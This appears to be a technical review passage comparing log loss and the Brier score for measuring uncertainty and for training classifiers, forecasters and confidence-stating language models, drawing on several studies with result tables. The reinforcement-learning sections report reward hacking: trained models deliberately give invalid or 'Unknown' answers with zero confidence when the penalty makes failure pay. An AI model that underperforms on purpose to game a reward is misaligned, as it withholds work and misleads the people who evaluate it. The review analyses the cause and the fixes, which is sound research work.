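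Wimmer and colleagues also think that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when a range of plausible probabilities moves without changing its width. Mutual information fails this test. They report 0.04 bits when the probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.08 bits when the range is 0.45 to 0.85. The 0.08 appears to be a mistake, since exact integration gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, which still differ. The difference is much larger for the earlier pairs of models, at 0.029 and 0.108 bits.

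Variance doesn't change when a range moves, so this criticism favors the Brier measure over the log measure. How much it should count depends on what people do with the probabilities. Someone who would take precautions against a 5% risk needs to know whether the risk is 0 or 20%, but would act the same way at 40% and 60%, so the first kind of uncertainty matters more to them.

A third criticism, that mutual information can fall when plausible probabilities spread out around the same average, seems to be wrong. Wimmer and colleagues illustrate it by comparing an even mixture of 0.45 and 0.95 with a uniform range from 0 to 1, but these have different averages. The later study by three of the same researchers, Hofman and colleagues, proves that the epistemic part never falls under any strictly proper loss when the average stays the same. This is because entropy is concave, so spreading the probabilities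 out cannot raise their average entropy, and the total uncertainty is unchanged.

### What the aleatoric part describes

The remaining criticism concerns treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Under an ideal measure, total and epistemic uncertainty would both be at their maximum before a learner has seen any data. If the two share a scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even when the labels are noisy. In practice, aleatoric uncertainty is estimated by averaging over models that may all be wrong, so the estimate can be higher or lower than the true value.

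Schweighofer and colleagues accept that the average entropy is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true aleatoric uncertainty. They instead define the aleatoric part as the uncertainty that comes from predicting with a particular model, and the epistemic part as the extra uncertainty from using that model in place of the true one. The right measure then depends on which model makes the predictions. Matching the measure to the model had a real but very small effect in a selective-prediction test with a single network. A measure designed for that network raised the score for average accuracy to 88.24, compared with 88.12 for the ensemble's ordinary entropy and a baseline of 79.67.

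The aleatoric part also depends on how much information the input contains. Vashurin and colleagues give the example "Who won the race?", which has no clear answer without knowing which race. They separate the uncertainty that a clarification would remove from the uncertainty that would remain, and give formulas for log loss, the Brier score and zero-one loss. In their experiments, which used only Shannon entropy, language models answered 1,971 factual questions, some ambiguous. The new measure identified the ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67, while ordinary total entropy did no better than guessing.

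Their formulas also show a practical advantage of the Brier score. There are three natural ways to measure disagreement in an ensemble: the average divergence of the models from their mean, of the mean from the models, or between pairs of models. Under the Brier score, the first two are equal and the third is twice as large, so all three rank inputs identically. Under log loss, they can differ greatly. For the models that predicted 0 and 0.2, the first measure is 0.108 bits and the other two are infinite, because one model assigned zero probability to an event to which the other assigned 0.2.

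### How the ensemble affects the result

There is no ground truth for an image's epistemic uncertainty. Repeated human labels can be used to check the aleatoric part, but tests such as detecting unfamiliar images only show whether a measure is useful for that task. These tests also evaluate the measure and the ensemble together, so either could cause a poor result.

Wimmer and colleagues showed that the same formulas can give very different uncertainties depending on the ensemble. They trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on shapes closer and closer to a square. They expected mainly aleatoric uncertainty to rise, because the right answer becomes less clear as the sides become more equal. This happened with an ensemble of ten separately trained networks, but with the Laplace method almost all of the increase was epistemic. On irregular polygons, which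 were absent from the training data, the Laplace method gave about five times as much total uncertainty as the ten networks.

The aleatoric estimate also depended on the amount of training data. With real photographs and digits, it started high and fell as the training set grew in three of four cases, even though the images were no less ambiguous. In another test, the team shrank the images in stages, one of which left only 3 × 3 pixels. Accuracy collapsed, but the epistemic part usually stayed low, because the networks were uncertain in the same way and so their predictions differed little.

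Hofman and colleagues' comparisons between losses are fairer in this respect, since each applies the three measures to the same predictions. Even so, in the Food101 test with house numbers, the log measure leads the Brier measure by 0.186 with dropout but by only 0.004 with the Laplace method. An engineer choosing between the two measures would learn more from testing them on their own ensemble than from either figure. Hofman and colleagues also leave open whether the training loss affects which measure works best.

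## Experiments that train models with each loss

A training loss determines how strongly each example changes a model. Two losses can have the same best possible forecast and still produce different models, because training uses limited data and a limited number of steps.

### Gradients

A typical yes-or-no classifier computes a number z and converts it into a forecast with the logistic function, q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each training step moves z in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the gradient, meaning the slope of the loss as z changes. The slope of the logistic function is q(1 − q), so the gradients are:

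- q − y for log loss;
- 2(q − y)q(1 − q) for the Brier score.

As q varies, log loss has a slope of (q − y)/(q(1 − q)), and the logistic function cancels the denominator. The Brier score has a slope of 2(q − y), with no denominator to cancel. Its gradient therefore keeps the factor q(1 − q) and almost vanishes near 0 and 1. If the event happens, the gradients are:

| Forecast | Log loss | Brier score |
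|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.333 | −0.667 | −0.296 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.162 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.020 |
| 0.001 | −0.999 | −0.002 |

When a model gives probability 0.001 to an event that happens, a training step with the Brier score barely changes the forecast. The gradient of the Brier score with respect to the logit is largest at a forecast of 1/3 and shrinks as the forecast falls from there toward 0. If the event keeps happening, a model that starts at 0.001 needs about 65 times as many small steps to reach 0.5 under the Brier score as under log loss, at the same learning rate. Many optimizers reduce this disadvantage by taking larger steps when gradients are small overall, but they help less when a few confident mistakes are mixed in with many ordinary examples.

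The Brier score's weak gradients on confident mistakes are useful when some labels are wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives an event a probability of 0.999, but the label says that it didn't happen. Under log loss, the gradient with respect to the logit is about twice as large as it would be for a forecast of 0.5. Under the Brier score, it is less than a hundredth as large. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier for routing court documents on the sum of the two losses. The stated reasons are that log loss corrects confident mistakes quickly and that the bounded Brier term is meant to stop a few bad labels from dominating.

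### Supervised comparisons

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of training is *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy in Classification Tasks* (2020), by Like Hui and Mikhail Belkin. Square loss did as well as log loss or better on most language and speech tasks, while log loss had a slight advantage on images. But Hui and Belkin applied square loss to the network's raw outputs, not to probabilities. For a raw output z and target y, the gradient is then 2(z − y), which doesn't vanish when the model is badly wrong. Raw outputs can also fall below 0 or above 1. The result shows that square loss can train good classifiers, but it doesn't test the Brier score on probability forecasts.

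*Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), includes a more direct comparison among its baselines. The researchers trained two models, each with 7 billion parameters, to predict whether a third model's answers were right, one using log loss and the other using the Brier score. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, both had a Brier score of 0.22. On six other datasets, the log-trained model did better, at 0.27 against 0.32. When the researchers repeated the experiment with mathematics problems, the two models tied at 0.15 on mathematics, but the Brier-trained model did better elsewhere, at 0.28 against 0.34. Neither loss therefore had a consistent advantage on unfamiliar questions.

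In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) compared training a small model on the sum of log loss and the Brier score with training it on log loss alone. The model gives a probability to each of several listed options. They trained each version three times on 12,800 examples and tested it on 10,027. Some test questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them, so the correct response was to give every option the same probability.

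| Measure | Log loss alone | Both losses | 95% interval for the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.6% | 72.0% | 0.0 to 0.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.007 to 0.016 |
| Confident answers without evidence | 20.0% | 17.5% | 0.7 to 4.3 points |

Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten bins by confidence. The intervals account for the choice of test questions. For the model trained on both losses, calibration error had a standard deviation of 0.012 between training runs, about as large as the improvement. The model passes each question through the same layers eight times. Averaging the probabilities from these passes was a simpler change with a much bigger effect, reducing the calibration error to 0.044. Gan and colleagues' comparison supports adding a Brier term to log loss, but it doesn't show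 how well the Brier score would work alone.

### Rewarding an answer and a confidence

Language models can also write their confidence as text, such as "0.8" after an answer. Engineers often train them to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-reward responses more likely. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does not encourage the model to express doubt. An obvious remedy is to subtract from the reward a proper loss on the stated confidence, with y = 1 if the answer was right and y = 0 if it was wrong.

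For any particular answer, this works as intended. If the answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating a confidence of p. Its expected reward is then

p − G(p),

where G is the entropy of the chosen loss. A weather forecaster can't change the probability of rain, so the entropy is a fixed cost. A language model can change p by giving a different answer, and one way to avoid the cost of uncertainty is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong.

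A model that writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, because it receives nothing for correctness and no penalty on confidence. Suppose it instead gives its best answer and states that answer's true probability of being right, p, as its confidence. Under log loss, its expected reward is then p minus the Shannon entropy in nats. This is negative when p is below about 0.648, so on such questions the model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately writing nonsense. Under the Brier score, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward.

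| Chance of being right | Log loss | Brier score | Brier score, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows that the Brier score isn't safe at every scale. Doubling it gives Brier's original version, summed over both outcomes, and deliberate failure then has a higher expected reward than any attempt with less than a 50% chance of success. Similarly, measuring log loss in bits rather than nats raises its threshold from 65% to 77%.

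If a right answer earns a bonus of λ, the expected reward is λp − G(p), where p is the probability that the answer is right and G is the entropy. The slope of this reward is λ − G′(p). Entropy rises fastest at p = 0, so answers that are more likely to be right always earn more if λ is at least G′(0). G′(0) is 1 for the ordinary Brier score, 2 for the summed version and infinite for log loss, so no finite bonus is large enough for log loss. The infinite slope, which gives rare events so much Shannon entropy, also means that a model can earn more from an answer it knows is wrong than from one with a small chance of being right.

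Damani and colleagues proved that adding the ordinary Brier score to a reward of 1 for correctness encourages both accuracy and honest confidence. They also proved that some finite bonus works for any bounded proper loss. (A line in their printed proof drops λ and reverses a sign, but the theorem is correct.)

### Do models learn to fail on purpose?

Damani and colleagues tested the prediction with a task in which the model saw zero to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then guessed the next draw and stated its confidence. The best guess usually had well under a 65% chance of being right. For each loss, they trained a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples, with that loss added to the reward for correctness.

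The copy trained on log loss gave an invalid answer with confidence 0 almost every time. Its accuracy was 0, and its Brier score and calibration error were both a perfect 0.00. The copy trained on the Brier score had an accuracy of 34.4%, a Brier score of 0.22 and a calibration error of 0.02. The prompt made the failure easy to find because it allowed the model to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure.

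On HotpotQA, where the prompt offered no such exit, the log-trained model did not collapse:

| Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness and log loss | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Training with either loss greatly improved calibration, and the difference between the two was small by comparison. The test had only 1,000 questions, so the gap of 2.6 percentage points in accuracy could be partly luck. The test may also have missed some deliberate failures, because its questions came with all the relevant paragraphs, whereas two thirds of the training questions were missing at least one. A model that deliberately failed only the hardest questions would have had fewer chances to do so in the test.

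Training with either loss requires a bonus for correctness. When Damani and colleagues trained a model only to minimize the Brier score of its stated confidence, it gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. In another version, they avoided this by applying the reward only to the part of the response about confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 when a single reward covered the whole response.

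### The size of the penalty

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models with a range of rewards and found deliberate failure on ordinary datasets. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of one of these models, which has 3 billion parameters, on selected groups of questions. HotpotQA-Modified is HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and DeepMath and BigMath are sets of mathematics problems.

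| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| With log loss | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| With log loss × 0.19 | 62.7 | 20.9 | 53.3 | 31.4 |
| With Brier score | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| With Brier score × 2 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Hybrid | 61.1 | 19.2 | 33.1 | 31.7 |

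The results on HotpotQA-Modified fit the theory well. Adding log loss without scaling it down cut accuracy by about two thirds on easy questions and nine tenths on hard ones. Doubling the Brier score reduced accuracy less, which is consistent with its lower threshold of 50%, and the drop was again largest on hard questions. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with confidence 0.

The theory doesn't predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose. On DeepMath, both of these rewards reduced accuracy to zero, although the model presumably had a good chance on many of the easier problems. On hard BigMath problems, doubling the Brier score lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, even though the model's usual accuracy was far below 50%. On the original HotpotQA, with no paragraphs removed, full-sized log loss lowered accuracy by only 1 point, much as Damani and colleagues had found. An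 incentive to fail matters only if the model happens to try failing during training and gets rewarded for it.

Scaling log loss down to about 0.19 of its usual size removed the model's incentive to fail on purpose. At that size, the expected reward rises with the chance of being right once that chance is above 1 in 203, and the lowest confidence the model could state was 1 in 202. Clipping forecasts also works, because it too limits the slope of the entropy. With forecasts confined to between 0.001 and 0.999, the steepest slope is ln 999 ≈ 6.9, so a bonus of 6.9 for a right answer is enough to remove the incentive under full-sized log loss.

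After this change, the two losses produced similar accuracy. The scaled-down log loss and the ordinary Brier score were within 0.7 points of each other on every group of questions except DeepMath, where log loss led by 2 to 3 points. The table of accuracies has no error bars, so even that lead may be due to chance.

### A hybrid of the two losses

The last row of the table is a reward that behaves like the Brier score at low confidence and log loss at high confidence. If the stated confidence is q, the model receives

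- q for a right answer;
- q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

Sean Wu and colleagues proposed this reward earlier in 2026. It is based on an imagined exam that gives 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a blank and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A sensible student answers only when their confidence is above t. The hybrid is the student's score averaged evenly over t from 0 to 1. This is the same calculation as averaging net benefit over all decision thresholds, and both give threshold t a weight of 1/(1 − t).

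A wrong answer at 99% confidence receives −3.6 under the hybrid, compared with −0.98 under the Brier reward, and the hybrid's penalty for wrong answers grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. But a better answer always has a higher expected reward, because the slope of that reward is −ln(1 − p), which is never negative. So a loss doesn't have to be bounded to be safe in this setting. Log loss is unsafe because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 0, and the hybrid has no such penalty.

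Although the hybrid reward is safe from deliberate failure, training with it gave lower accuracy on DeepMath than training with the ordinary Brier reward. Accuracy was 33.1%, 22.6% and 29.2% on easy, medium and hard problems with the hybrid, compared with 51.1%, 38.0% and 39.8% with the Brier reward. Tan and colleagues describe the accuracies of the safe rewards as largely similar, which isn't true of these figures. The hybrid's accuracy may be lower because it gives little reward for uncertain answers. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success receives 0.05 on average, compared with 0.09 under the Brier reward and 0.30 when only correctness counts. A model may learn slowly when its early successes receive so little reward.

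Tan and colleagues designed a range of rewards to control overconfidence, with the hybrid at one end. The Brier reward penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally for errors of the same size. The hybrid penalizes overconfidence more, while other rewards in the range penalize underconfidence more. Models were generally less overconfident when trained with rewards closer to the hybrid. The main exception was on DeepMath, where a 4-billion-parameter model often failed to write its answers in the required format.

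### Training a forecaster

A language model can't fail deliberately when it forecasts world events, because its answer can't change whether an event happens. Either loss can therefore serve as the whole reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared the two with three other proper losses in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on yes-or-no questions built from news stories, such as whether a particular candidate would win an election. The questions covered periods of 7 to 90 days, and the model saw only articles published before the forecast date. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, of which 28.5% resolved as yes.

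During training, the model wrote eight responses to each question, and the algorithm made responses with above-average rewards more likely. The forecast was text, so its gradient didn't pass through a logistic function, but the two losses still emphasized different mistakes. Suppose an event happens after forecasts of 0.01 and 0.05. Their rewards differ by 1.61 under log loss and 0.08 under the Brier score. For forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, the differences are 0.41 and 0.20. Log loss therefore gives the first pair about four times as much weight as the second, and the Brier score gives it less than half as much. Turtel and colleagues clipped forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which narrowed the difference between the losses for the most confident mistakes.

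Two of the other losses came from the family of threshold weights that Merkle and Steyvers used. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low thresholds, with a peak at 1/8, while Beta(8,8) puts 90% of its weight between 0.3 and 0.7. The third was the spherical score. For the test, each model gave five forecasts per question:

| Trained on | Log loss (nats) | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
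|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical score | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No further training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

For comparison, always forecasting 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204 and a log loss of 0.598. All five kinds of training improved the Brier score, and the 95% interval for each improvement excluded zero. Beta(8,8) helped least, probably because it gives only 0.4% of its weight to thresholds below 0.2. Its loss is therefore almost the same whether a model forecasts 5% or 15%.

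Each of the two main models did better on the loss it was trained on, but the margins were tiny and depended on how the researchers combined the five forecasts. The Brier-trained model did better on both losses when the researchers scored either a single forecast per question or the median of the five. The log-trained model had the lower calibration error in every case.

### Different kinds of error

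Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the improvement in Brier score into three parts. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Information is the extent to which forecasts vary with what later happens, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. By this estimate, both main models reduced the untrained model's Brier score by about 10%, but they did so differently:

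| Trained on | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier score | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

The Brier-trained model seems to have picked up more relevant evidence, while the log-trained model gave steadier forecasts. Consistent with this, taking the median forecast, which removes some of the noise, reduced log loss by 0.016 nats for the Brier-trained model and by only 0.008 for the log-trained one. Turtel and colleagues suggest that a noisy model with little bias may be attractive to people who can combine several forecasts, and a steadier one to people who act on a single forecast. They think the extra information may be especially valuable for ranking cases or setting priorities.

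The Brier-trained model also wrote longer responses, averaging 1,089 tokens compared with 454. The extra reasoning might account for some of its additional information. If so, the loss had an indirect effect by changing how much the model wrote before giving a number.

### Repeating the training

The main comparison used one training run per loss, and reinforcement learning can give different results when only the random seed changes. Turtel and colleagues therefore ran the training three times for each of the two main losses:

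| Measure | Log-trained: three runs | Mean | Brier-trained: three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (nats) | 0.510, 0.510, 0.518 | 0.513 | 0.526, 0.527, 0.520 | 0.524 |
| Brier score | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 |
| Calibration error | 0.034, 0.031, 0.063 | 0.043 | 0.073, 0.059, 0.065 | 0.066 |
| AUROC | 0.743, 0.740, 0.735 | 0.740 | 0.733, 0.733, 0.752 | 0.740 |

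The Brier-trained model lost its small lead in Brier score and its lead in AUROC. The log-trained model's mean Brier score was better by 0.001, which is less than the standard error of the difference. Its calibration error was also lower, by about twice the standard error, but the worst log-trained run was less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained run.

The difference in log loss is the most convincing, at about three times its standard error. Every log-trained run had a lower log loss than every Brier-trained run, although the closest two differed by only 0.001 nats. With three runs in each group, all the runs in one group would still do better than all the runs in the other about one time in ten if the training loss made no difference.

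The results from the split into bias, information and noise replicated better. Across the three runs, the Brier-trained models again had more information and more noise. The statistical model gave both differences a probability above 99.9%, assuming that it describes the forecasts correctly. The equal AUROC scores are consistent with these differences, because extra noise can cancel the benefit of extra information when ranking events.

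All the runs used the same learning rate and other settings. The outcome could depend on the relative scale of the two losses, as with Gans's theorem about log loss. Tuning the settings separately for each loss might change these small differences.

### Which loss gives better calibration?

Calibration is the main practical reason to train on a proper loss, and the experiments disagree about which one is better for it. These are the direct comparisons:

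| Training and test | Calibration error, log loss | Calibration error, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting correct answers, HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| The same models on other datasets | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Predicting correct answers, mathematics | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The same models on other datasets | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Answering with a stated confidence, HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| The same models on other datasets | 0.21 | 0.21 |
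| Forecasting news events, mean of three runs | 0.043 | 0.066 |

The first six rows come from Damani and colleagues and the last from Turtel and colleagues. Log loss does better in three rows, the Brier score in two, and they tie in two. The largest differences are on unfamiliar datasets, where errors are high under both losses and which loss does better depends on the training data. Only the last row averages several runs, and in that experiment two runs with the same loss differed by as much as 0.032, more than the gap between the two losses.

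A badly scaled reward has an effect far outside this range. Tan and colleagues' model went from solving about half of the easy DeepMath problems to none when they added log loss at full size or doubled the Brier score. An engineer who trains a model to answer questions and state its confidence should therefore check the size of the penalty before choosing between the two losses.
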